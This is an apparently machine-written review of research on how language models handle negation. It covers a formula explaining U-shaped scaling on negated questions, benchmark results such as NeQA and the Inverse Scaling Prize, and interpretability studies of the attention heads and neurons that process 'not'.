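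The model can then get the negated question right in two ways. It may know that a beagle is a dog and register the "not", which has probability pq. Or it may think that a beagle is a pigeon and also miss the "not", so that the two mistakes cancel out. That has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Together:

negated accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A small model that answers the original questions at chance (p = 0.5) and registers one negation in ten (q = 0.1) scores 50% on the negated versions. A larger model that answers 90% of the original questions correctly, with q still at 0.1, scores 18%. If p then reaches 0.95 and q reaches 0.9, the score rises to 86%, so accuracy follows a U-shaped curve.

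The same formula can be written as

negated accuracy = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

which shows where the curve turns. While q is below one half, every gain in p lowers the score. A model that knows most of the answers beats chance only once q passes one half, but its score can start to recover earlier. Going from p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 to p = 0.92 and q = 0.3 raises it from 18% to 33%, still well below guessing.

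The two models are equally blind to negation, even though the score drops from 50% for the small model to 18% for the larger one. Both repeat 90% of their correct original answers, which gives an answer change rate of 10%. The small model scores higher only because it can't correctly say what a beagle is, even without negation.

This simplified formula assumes that p and q are independent, meaning that a model is as likely to register "not" in a question it can answer as in one it can't. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat their confident answers more often, which suggests that q is lower for well-known facts. If so, the true score would be lower than the formula predicts. The formula also treats registering a negation as all or nothing, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that "not" often moves the logits in the right direction without changing the answer. Some small models may also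 always choose option A, which gives 50% on a balanced test regardless of which questions they can answer.

### Prompts that ask for a wrong answer

*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) tested GPT-3 and OPT, an open model family from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers took 300 items from each of nine existing datasets, three for common-sense reasoning, three for sentence completion and three for question answering. They ran every item twice, once with an instruction such as "Generate the correct answer to the following question" and once with "incorrect" in place of "correct".

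On all nine tasks, larger models tended to do better with the original instruction and worse with the negated one. The average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size. The formula explains why this average is informative. Averaging the negated accuracy with the original accuracy p gives

average = ½ + q(p − ½)

If q is zero, the average is 50% no matter how much the model knows. This also holds for tasks with more than two options, because Jang and colleagues counted any wrong option as a correct reply to the negated prompt. The models clearly knew many of the answers, so an average of 50% means the word "incorrect" had almost no effect on them.

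Other approaches did little better. InstructGPT and T0, another instruction-tuned family, did slightly better but also got worse with size. A few solved examples in the prompt lifted the average clearly above 50% only for the largest GPT-3, and only in question answering. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned three small OPT models on up to 10,000 negated prompts per task. These models got better at negated prompts and worse at the original ones, so the average stayed at about 50%. All the training examples were negated, so a model could succeed on them by always choosing a wrong option, without reading the instruction.

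For comparison, three 13-year-olds answered 100 items from each of three tasks, half with the original instruction and half with the negated one. The best method for the models scored 31.3% lower than they did on average.

Jang and colleagues suspect that training text favors positive statements so heavily that a large model treats a negation word as a grammatical error. This conjecture fits an inserted "not" better than it fits their own prompts, because "incorrect" doesn't look like a mistake in a normal sentence such as "Generate the incorrect answer."

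Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 and OPT, which weren't trained to follow instructions, ignored the whole instruction and not just the negation in it. In the question-answering tasks, both prompts have the same question between the instruction and the answer. A control instruction without a negation, such as "pick the longer option", would have shown whether the models followed instructions at all. The decline in InstructGPT and T0 suggests that a failure to follow instructions isn't the full explanation.

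### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize. The organizers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't show clearly enough that the failure would matter in practice.

One of the winners was a negation task called NeQA, by Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang. They took multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, a collection of elementary science questions, kept those containing "is", and added "not" after it. The beagle question above is one of the 300 examples. The wording is sometimes awkward, but crowd workers agreed with the intended answer in 98% of the cases they checked.

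McKenzie and colleagues measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Small models scored about 50%. Beyond roughly 10²² operations, many model series fell below chance, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and every series from Anthropic. Most of them were still getting worse at their largest size. One exception was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on outputs that people rated highly. Its accuracy fell and then rose again as scale increased.

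McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. In NeQA, the distractor is the question without "not". Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Larger models learn the distractor first and confidently give its answer, which is wrong. An even larger model might learn the real task, and its score would recover. In the formula, p rises before q.

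*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on PaLM, a Google model family. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Of the 11 winning tasks, four still showed inverse scaling, six showed U-shaped scaling and one improved with size. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on the negation task, in percent, by number of parameters.

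| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| With one solved example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| With the same example and its reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Without an example, the largest model did better than the second largest but still worse than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues object that it also remained below the smallest PaLM models. But with 300 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the difference between 40.0% and 43.7% is too small to rank the models. The fall to 29% and the partial recovery are large enough to be real.

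A U-shape based on four models is still fragile, because a single score can change the label for the whole task. In an early version of the paper, Jason Wei accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on this task and another one. With the other task's 44.8% in place of 29.0%, the scores from 8 billion parameters upward would be 46.3%, 44.8% and 40.0%, a steady decline.

The last row of the table shows that size wasn't the only obstacle. The 62-billion-parameter model more than doubled its score when the solved example included the reasoning, so it could handle the negation with that help. Wei and colleagues did not test why the curve turns, and they call the distractor explanation speculative.

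### NeQA and its two component skills

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) expanded their NeQA dataset to 1,718 questions and tested the explanation more directly. They took 500 questions from OpenBookQA and 1,218 from the negated statements that Kassner and Schütze had used on BERT. The two options for each of the 1,218 were the original answer and the misleading word from Kassner and Schütze's experiment with "Talk? Birds can ___". The OpenBookQA questions cover six kinds of negation, including "does not cause", "cannot", "unable" and an added instruction to choose the wrong answer.

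Some of the results come from strange questions. "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?" has the options "baku" and "kidnapped". For "National Film Board of Canada does not work in the field of?", the answer key lists "art" as correct and "animation" as wrong, which is hard to defend. However, making the wrong option more or less plausible had little effect on the scaling trends.

Zhang and colleagues used only 100 questions in the experiments. To make the trends easier to see, they drew these from the 944 in subsets where accuracy on the original questions clearly rose with model size. By the formula, a negation-blind model's accuracy should fall most steeply on the negated versions of these questions, so the curves don't show how common the decline is. But the subsets they left out support the explanation. On two of them, GPT-3's accuracy barely rose with size on the original questions and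 didn't fall much on the negated ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared three main prompts on four GPT-3 models, listed here from smallest to largest. With the question alone, accuracy showed inverse scaling, falling with model size (54%, 54%, 36% and 33%). With an added hint that a negated question calls for the wrong answer to the original, scaling was U-shaped, as accuracy fell and then recovered (55%, 47%, 35% and 51%). The strongest prompt included three solved examples with reasoning, and scaling became positive (48%, 48%, 53% and 65%).

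The solved examples show the model a procedure, which is to answer the question without the negation and then "take the other answer". The formula assumes the same rule. The improvement shows that large models can follow this procedure when the prompt includes it, but it is weaker evidence of how they interpret "not" without such examples.

Switching to a stronger model family had a similar effect. Given only the question, the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 scored 61%, 53%, 48%, 31%, 56% and 71%. Zhang and colleagues call this U-shaped, but the last three scores belong to successive versions of the same model, davinci, which OpenAI trained in different ways and whose sizes it hasn't published. Scores only fall in the part of the series that follows size, which ends at the first davinci version, and the later recovery may be entirely due to better training.

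Some of the scaling labels are also generous for a test with 100 questions, where the margin of error is about ten points. Jurassic, a model family from AI21 Labs, scored 49%, 53% and 51% with the reasoning examples. Zhang and colleagues count this as positive scaling, but it looks flat.

Solved examples without reasoning lowered the score of the first instruction-tuned davinci from 31% to 9%, and that of Cohere's largest model from 38% to 8%. McKenzie and colleagues also found that examples harmed Anthropic's larger models on NeQA. Under the formula, if q is close to zero, a score of 9% means that the model would answer about 91% of the original questions correctly. The examples may have raised p by teaching the model how to answer multiple-choice questions, without teaching it to account for the negation. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn the format from such examples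 rather than the relation between question and answer. The same examples raised the scores of the two later davinci versions, which already handled negation better, from 56% to 79% and from 71% to 80%.

### Checking the formula

Zhang and colleagues split NeQA into question answering and negation understanding and measured each. They used the original questions to test question answering. To test negation understanding, they showed the model pairs such as "Child wants love." and "Child does not want love." and asked whether the sentences were the same or different.

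A model that can't tell them apart scores 50% by guessing, so they convert the score into a probability:

q = (score − 50%) ÷ 50%

They then combine it with p in the same formula as above. In their simulation, p rises in a straight line with scale, while q stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. The combined curve is U-shaped.

Their published scores can also be used to check the formula on ten real models. The "Formula" column in the table below shows the formula's result for the two measured skills, with q set to zero where the same-or-different score is below 50%. All figures are percentages and come from prompts without hints or examples.

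| Model | Original questions | Same or different | Formula | Actual NeQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 44 | 49 | 56 | 54 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 47 | 50 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-3 curie | 61 | 22 | 39 | 36 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 76 | 53 | 27 | 33 |
| Instruction-tuned ada | 41 | 63 | 54 | 61 |
| Instruction-tuned babbage | 47 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| Instruction-tuned curie | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| Instruction-tuned davinci, version 1 | 88 | 51 | 14 | 31 |
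| Instruction-tuned davinci, version 2 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| Instruction-tuned davinci, version 3 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 71 |

The formula gets the direction right, including the low point at version 1 of davinci. It is within seven points for seven of the ten models, but most of those matches are weak evidence because the formula gives a score near 50%, whatever q is, when a model gets about half of the original questions right. Models with a high p are better tests, and the formula is off by 17 to 29 points for the three instruction-tuned davinci versions.

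Version 3 recognized almost every negated sentence as different from the original, yet it answered only 71% of the negated questions correctly. That score would require q to be about 0.73, not 0.98. Evidently, it is easier for a model to notice that two sentences differ, when they are side by side and the prompt asks about it, than to use a "not" to choose an answer. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that some components of a model process negation correctly even when the model's answer is wrong.

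Zhang and colleagues say they intend the split to explain the direction of the trends, not to predict exact scores, and it explains the direction reasonably well. It also accounts for why, in the tests with Kassner and Schütze's misleading words, the inverse scaling was stronger when the original answer was put before the question ("Apple? iPhone is not made by"). This is expected if the extra word biases the model further towards the original answer.

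### Why q rises late

To see what delays the second skill, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of different sizes on film reviews, each followed by a verdict. Most verdicts were plain, such as "This does suggest it is good", and a small share contained "not". The models then completed both kinds of verdict for new reviews.

After one pass through the data, accuracy on negated verdicts fell with model size when 0.01% of the training verdicts contained "not", fell and then rose at 0.1%, and rose at 1%. After three passes, it fell and then rose with size at 0.01%, and rose at 0.1%. Accuracy on plain verdicts rose with size in every case. A model thus seems to need a certain number of negated examples before it stops treating them like plain ones, with larger models needing fewer.

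Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training reduces the average error. When negated sentences are rare, a model can make that average very low while still getting them wrong. The negated sentences account for enough of the remaining error to matter only after the model has learned most of the plain ones. They did not test this intuition, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on a single sentence pattern is far simpler than training a large model on ordinary text.

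### Size in the models of 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) still presents the old trend as a general finding, citing Truong and colleagues for the result that larger models are no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or even less sensitive, and that only instruction fine-tuning helps. But Truong and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and newer comparisons mostly show larger models doing better. Kim and colleagues found far less repetition in the largest LLaMA3.1 model than in the smallest. Yoon and colleagues found that the average answer change rate rose with each increase in Gemma 3 model size, though not on every source.

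In an early version of their paper, Vrabcová and colleagues wrote that increasing model size "consistently improves" how models handle negation, contrary to previous work. In the published version, *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, they write only that it may. Their test pairs each plain hypothesis with a negated one, so overall accuracy follows the averaged formula, ½ + q(p − ½). For a model that does better than guessing on plain items, this average can't fall merely because p rises. It would hide a steep decline in the score on the negated half, as Jang and colleagues' averages did. The disagreement with earlier work may therefore be smaller than it looks, at least where it rests on overall accuracy.

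On easy two-choice questions, the mechanism behind the old decline now has little effect. The last davinci version in the table already answered 95% of the original questions correctly. When p is that high, accuracy on the negated questions is roughly q, and learning more facts can hardly lower it.

Open questions are different. Nearly every answer except Madrid is correct for "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model that gets the original question wrong will usually get the negated one right whether or not it registers "not". The accuracy is then about

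negated accuracy ≈ 1 − p(1 − q)

which falls as p rises for any q below 1. For example, a model that registers 60% of negations scores 88% if it knows 30% of the answers and 68% if it knows 80%. Inverse scaling can therefore still appear in plain accuracy, even in models that handle negation fairly well.

The term p(1 − q) is Kim and colleagues' BLD score. The Gemma 3 averages give a score of roughly 20% for the smallest model, 22% for the middle one and 17% for the largest, although the answer change rate rises with size. These figures are approximate because they multiply averages over six very different sources. But a test that reported only accuracy could make the middle model look worse than the smallest, even though it is less blind to negation, because it has more correct answers to repeat.

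The evidence for a decline in vision-language models is more recent, and it is weak. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) describe "a hint of" a U-shaped trend on negated questions about images and attribute it to the same two skills.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in 19 open vision-language models from four families, including Gemma 3. They compared models of different sizes on narrow categories of question. The smaller model did better by their criterion in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In 87% of the affected categories, performance changed unevenly with size rather than declining steadily. The strongest cases involve tasks such as jigsaw puzzles and detecting manipulated images, so they are not direct evidence about negation. They do show that performance in current models can still dip at one size, and that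 the dip needn't continue at the next.

Such a dip may also come from chance differences between training runs rather than from competing skills. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models were trained to count, average accuracy over many runs followed a U-shaped curve as model size increased. Accuracy rose steadily with size among the successful runs, but the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded at the middle sizes. Developers usually release only one fully trained model per size, so readers of a published series can't tell an unlucky run from a real effect of size. Closed models can't be arranged by size at all when their parameter counts are unknown, which is why Saxena and colleagues left them out.

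## What happens to "not" inside a language model

When "not" shifts a model's preference in the right direction but the model still gives the original answer, part of the model has responded to the negation and another part has outweighed it. Researchers have looked for both parts in open models, whose internal values anyone can read and change.

These models are all transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token of the prompt and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer adds to the vector in two ways. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network of thousands of neurons transforms the vector in place. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into logits for the next token.

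Most of the evidence comes from three tools. The logit lens converts a vector from the middle of the network directly into scores for words, which shows roughly what the vector would contribute to the answer. Ablation switches a component off and measures what changes. Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another, for example from the original prompt into the negated one, to test whether they change the answer.

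### From "not" to "mammal"

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". Both are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair consists of a negated prompt and an original prompt that has "indeed" in place of "not".

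Processing a negation takes more computation than recalling an ordinary fact. In "The Colosseum is in the country of ___", "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the logit of "Italy", and the model only has to add the two effects. In a phrase like "not an amphibian", "not" favours no particular answer on its own, so the model has to combine it with "amphibian" before it can affect the choice between "frog" and "mammal".

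Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model could do this. With suppression, it raises the logits of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. With construction, it represents "not an amphibian" as its own concept, which raises the logits of mammals and other suitable animals.

As early as layer 4, a simple classifier could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the prompt contained "not", using only the vector at "amphibian". Attention heads had evidently copied information about the negation to the word it negates. This test is easy to pass because the classifier needs only a trace of "not", which can be present without affecting the model's answer.

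To find where the negation affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues devised a form of ablation called attention sinking, which restricts an attention head to the current token and the first token of the prompt, a start marker without content. Heads with nothing useful to copy tend to attend to that marker anyway. In the six models tested, 64% to 80% of the final token's attention already went to these two positions, so the restriction should disturb the model less than removing the head's output.

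Zhou and colleagues applied this restriction to the final token a few layers at a time. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they restricted layers around layer 14. Patching in attention outputs from the original prompt pointed to the same layers. Attention heads in the middle of the network therefore carry the negation to the final token, where the model predicts the answer.

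The logit lens gives an idea of what those heads contribute. Their output favoured "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for such words among the ten that each attention layer promoted most, and found at least one in more than 80% of prompts. In more than 30%, the most strongly demoted words included one related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

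The 80% figure comes from a lenient test. The annotator searched nine layers, or 90 words per prompt, and needed only one match. The worked example in its instructions accepted "commercial" and "remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Running the same search on the original prompts would show how many matches appear without a negation. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain why the matches peaked at layer 14, where ablation did the most damage. The comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence, because the number of readable words in a list doesn't measure how strongly a layer promotes or suppresses an answer.

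In the last step, feed-forward networks from roughly layer 17 to layer 25 turn the negated concept into an answer. Zhou and colleagues studied this step with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into a small number of separate patterns. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one pattern promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found readable patterns for only eight, so the evidence for this step is weak.

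### Late attention favours the original answer

A model that carries out all these steps should answer "mammal", but the models ranked the original answer higher about half the time. The table gives results for all six models in percent. The last two columns show accuracy on negated prompts after Zhou and colleagues sank all attention from a certain layer onward, and the starting layer that worked best.

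| Model | Original prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention off | Off from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
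| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

Guessing doesn't explain the scores near 50%, because it wouldn't produce a sensitivity of at least 95%. The choice of words doesn't explain them either. With several acceptable answers on each side, accuracy on negated prompts was only somewhat higher (53% to 64%), and sensitivity was at least 97%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut heads", which promote words that commonly go with a concept whether or not a negation precedes it, producing sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Sinking late attention improved every model, with gains ranging from 7.8 points in Qwen2.5 to 20.7 points in Mistral.

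By the best layer for the ablation, accuracy on the original prompts had almost reached its normal level, so the ablation probably didn't help only by making the models less likely to give the original answer to any prompt. Reading the answer from a middle layer with the logit lens, which skips the later feed-forward networks as well as the later attention, raised Llama's score only from 50.5% to 53.6%. In Llama, at least, the late feed-forward networks seem to help, and the harm comes from attention.

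Shortcut heads account for only part of the failure. The table shows that switching off late attention removed 18% to 38% of errors on negated prompts, depending on the model. These figures are slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they used for the final score. They note that switching off attention in a narrower band of layers might work better.

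Zhou and colleagues also tracked when the bias appears in OLMo 2, whose developers release copies saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pre-training, then rose again and levelled off, although the model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage. They suggest that the shortcut heads formed during the drop. The curve resembles the U-shape found across model sizes and may have the same explanation, that the model learns that frogs are amphibians before it learns to use "not" effectively. Accuracy alone can't show which heads were responsible, but sinking the late attention in each saved copy would test that directly.

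### Where "Paris" comes from

Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, on their factual and visual questions. They began with successes, in which the model replaced the original answer with another of the right kind, for instance "Paris" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" To judge how much each component matters, they measured how much of the effect of "not" an intervention undoes:

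share undone = (gap under negation − gap after the intervention) ÷ (gap under negation − gap on the original prompt)

The gap is the log-probability of the new answer ("Paris") minus that of the original answer ("Madrid"). If an intervention on the negated prompt returns the gap to its value on the original prompt, the share is 100%.

"Not" had almost no direct effect on the final token (a share of 1.3%) and influenced it mainly through other words. In layers 8 to 11, attention carried the influence of "not" to words such as "the capital of", which specify the kind of answer needed. In layers 22 to 25, those words and others passed it on to the final token. This resembles the route that Zhou and colleagues found. In both kinds of prompt, the negation first affects the words that follow it, and middle layers then carry its effect to the end of the prompt.

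The negation signal that reaches the final token doesn't yet specify an answer. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the final token's vector on the original prompt from its vector on the negated prompt. In Gemma 3-12B, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity to their mean was 0.85, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they subtracted this shared direction from the vector on negated prompts, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

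Part of the shared direction may reflect an extra word in the prompt, because these original questions have no word in place of "not", whereas Zhou and colleagues' prompts use "indeed". The evidence for a single negation direction also comes mainly from Gemma, because other models show the effect less clearly. In a follow-up on factual questions, with a layer chosen for each model, removing the direction undid 32% of the effect of negation in Gemma 3-12B, 21% in Llama 3.1-8B and 5% in Qwen3.5-9B.

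Once the signal reaches the final token, later attention heads that normally retrieve the answer from "Spain" attend to that word less. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and promote cities in general. For a colour question, one such head promoted "color", "colour" and "pigment". Feed-forward neurons then promote particular candidates, such as "Paris" for cities, and these are much the same whatever the original answer was.

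Yoon and colleagues tested these components by resetting them to their values on the original prompt. Resetting five heads undid 21.4% of the effect of negation, against 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. Resetting 256 of the roughly 353,000 neurons in the later layers undid 24.7%, against 0.1% for randomly chosen neurons. Resetting both the heads and the neurons undid 35.2%, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere.

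The same pattern appeared in the final token's vector as a whole. Yoon and colleagues found a few dimensions that determine the category of the answer and others that determine the candidate within it. Negation left the category largely unchanged and moved the candidate in a similar direction for all questions in a category, towards the answer the model gives most often under negation. This would explain why models do worse when that answer is also the original answer.

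One result doesn't fit this division of labour well. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation causes in the 256 neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3, but that of the alternative also fell by 1.1. So the neurons that supposedly promote an alternative act largely by suppressing the original answer, at least when amplified. This makes it harder to tell whether suppression or construction matters more, because the same components can do both.

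### Weaker changes in the failures

Yoon and colleagues then compared successes with failures, in which Gemma 3-12B repeated its original answer. The same changes occurred in both but were weaker in the failures. In successful cases, one head in layer 31 gave 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain" on the original prompts and 8.6% on the negated ones. In failures, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

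Harder questions might have caused this difference. To check, the researchers looked at 150 questions that the model answered correctly with some negation words but not others, for example succeeding with "not" and failing with "never". The head still gave more attention to the answer-related words in the failures (16.2%) than in the successes (8.5%).

This head is a better indicator of failure than a cause of it. In the successful cases, restoring what it normally retrieves from those words undid only 0.8% of the effect of negation. On 606 failures, Yoon and colleagues removed that contribution from five retrieval heads at once, and the model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons lowered repetition to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. In the other three models, doing both lowered repetition to between 54% and 67%.

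Yoon and colleagues describe a correction that is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. Their measurements are better evidence that the correction is weak than that the answer's support is strong. Models do repeat confident answers more often, but the retrieval heads in question did not support the original answer more strongly when the correction failed than when it succeeded. In Gemma 3-4B, they supported it less when the correction failed. Other components seem to make an answer hard to correct.

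### Override or weak correction

Zhou and colleagues thus attribute failures to late attention overriding a mechanism that works. Yoon and colleagues instead attribute them to a mechanism that is too weak, and they based a training method on this diagnosis.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. In the earlier invented example, "not" raises the gap between "mammal" and "frog" from −6 to −1, and the model still answers "frog". If late attention contributes −2 to the negated gap, switching it off raises the gap to +1 and the model answers correctly. But strengthening the effect of "not" from +5 to +7 also raises the gap to +1. Either repair would work whatever caused the error, so we can't infer the cause from a successful repair.

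The explanations make different predictions about the middle layers. If a shortcut overrides a working mechanism, the middle layers should respond to "not" as strongly in failures as in successes, and only later layers should differ. If the correction is too weak, the middle layers should already respond less in failures. The weaker changes that Yoon and colleagues found seem to support their own explanation, that the correction is too weak. However, the head in layer 31 comes after the layers that deliver the negation signal, so its behaviour could reflect either a weak signal or later interference.

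The two groups may also be describing some of the same heads. A head that keeps retrieving "Madrid" from "Spain" despite the negation could be described as either a shortcut or an insufficient correction. However, removing the contributions of five such heads prevented only about 5% of the repeated answers in Gemma 3-12B, far less than Zhou and colleagues achieved by sinking late attention. Zhou and colleagues, though, switched off every head from the middle or later part of the network to the end, and measured only the choice between two words.

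The prompts also differ. "Not a gas" has an obvious complement in "solid" or "liquid", so a model can construct a useful concept for it, but "not the capital of Spain" describes almost everything, and a commonly named city is a reasonable answer. Some of the disagreement about how models find an alternative may come from this difference in prompts.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) makes a comparison close to the one needed here, but with prohibitions instead of negated questions. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", with and without an instruction not to use that word. Rana then compared cases where the model used the forbidden word with cases where it avoided it, choosing cases in which the word had been about equally probable without the instruction.

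The model used the forbidden word more often when it was initially confident in that word. It did so in 5% of samples when the word's initial probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. But the instruction's effect varied greatly even among words with an initial probability of at least 80%, lowering the probability by an average of 90 percentage points in successes and 19 in failures. Rana acknowledges that some of this difference is automatic, because a case counts as a failure only if the forbidden word remains probable.

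Failures and successes looked alike until the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's logit more in failures, adding 12.4 in the final layer compared with 9.7 in successes. Attention in the final layer lowered the logit in both groups, but slightly less in failures (by 0.8 against 1.2). Attention to the instruction was nearly identical in both groups.

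Zhou and colleagues also found this late divergence, but the components played different roles. In the base version of Qwen2.5, they improved accuracy by switching attention off from layer 23 onwards. In Rana's experiment, attention at the end of the network worked against the forbidden word, so switching it off might make the word more likely. The difference could come from instruction tuning or from the task.

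Llama-3.1-8B is a good candidate for a direct test because both groups studied a version of it. Researchers could match failures and successes by the logit gap on the original prompt, then compare how strongly the middle layers respond to "not". An equal response would favour the shortcut explanation, and a weaker response in the failures would favour the weak-correction explanation. Researchers could also check which errors remain after sinking late attention. If they are mostly the cases where the model's original answer was most confident, each explanation may account for different errors.

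### "Do not mention X"

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in language models. They gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

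The word was much more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text. The effect was strongest when the text in between was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated earlier content. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or no rebound.

Mann and colleagues conclude that telling a model not to mention a word makes it more likely to produce that word. Their main measure uses the same instruction followed by the longest texts as its baseline, so it shows that the word is more probable shortly after its mention than much later, not that the instruction makes it more probable. Earlier experiments with BERT and GPT-Neo found that models tend to repeat words from the prompt, so "Do mention sheep" might have the same effect. Testing that prompt and one that leaves out sheep would separate the effect of the negation from that of the mention.

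Mann and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in Llama-3-8B and found that 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that most strongly promoted the forbidden word were in layers 12 to 17. This range includes the layers that Zhou and colleagues found useful for negation in Llama-3.1-8B and those where switching off attention began to help. Heads that process "not" may compete in these layers with heads that repeat what the prompt mentions, but the two studies used different tasks and model versions.

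In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors when the prompt mentioned it, prohibited it or left it out. They excluded cases in which the model used the prohibited word anyway. The concept was easier to detect after a prohibition than when the prompt had left it out, but generally no easier than after a plain mention. At the final token, the trace of a prohibited concept peaked within the first few layers and then faded, whereas that of a mentioned concept stayed strong.

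Forbidding a concept therefore leaves more of it in the model than not mentioning it, as expected when the prompt names it. There is little sign that "not" adds a rebound beyond the effect of the mention itself. Overall attention to the forbidden concept was lower than after a plain mention, although a few heads attended to it more, with the largest increase in a layer 14 head. Zhou and colleagues found that layers around that depth were important for applying negation in the same model, so the extra attention may be part of excluding the concept rather than a failure to exclude it.

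A prohibition sometimes backfires. Rana compared each prompt containing a prohibition with the same question without it, and found that the prohibition raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In most failures, it lowered the probability, but not enough to stop the model from producing the word.

### Comparison with people

Psychologists have long debated how human readers process negation. In the classical account, as Yoon and colleagues summarize it, people first represent the statement without the negation and then revise it. The 1983 brain recordings that inspired Ettinger's test of BERT are part of this research. Later studies suggest that the two stages overlap, and that context and the available alternatives influence the meaning from the start.

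Yoon and colleagues contrast language models with people. Someone who crosses Madrid off a list of cities has to know that it is the capital of Spain, and the better they know it, the easier the task is. The models appear to retrieve less information about Spain and fall back on a default city. That process includes no step for checking the default city against the answer to exclude, which would explain why a model can know the capital well and still name it.

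Zhou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They cite neuroscience research as evidence that people construct a representation of the negated concept, which would resemble the mechanism they found in models. Both groups cite a 2024 study by Arianna Zuanazzi and colleagues. According to its title, negation "mitigates rather than inverts" the brain's representation of adjectives. Taken at face value, this fits suppression better, since it suggests that the brain represents "not hot" as a weaker "hot" rather than constructing "cold".

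Both comparisons are loose because the human studies mostly concern people reading or checking statements, not answering odd questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

### Small models and fixed wordings

Several studies have found that the middle of the network matters for negation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B on tasks such as finding the negation word in a sentence, and found the most influential attention heads in the middle to late layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) found the strongest effects in layers 4 to 6 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small.

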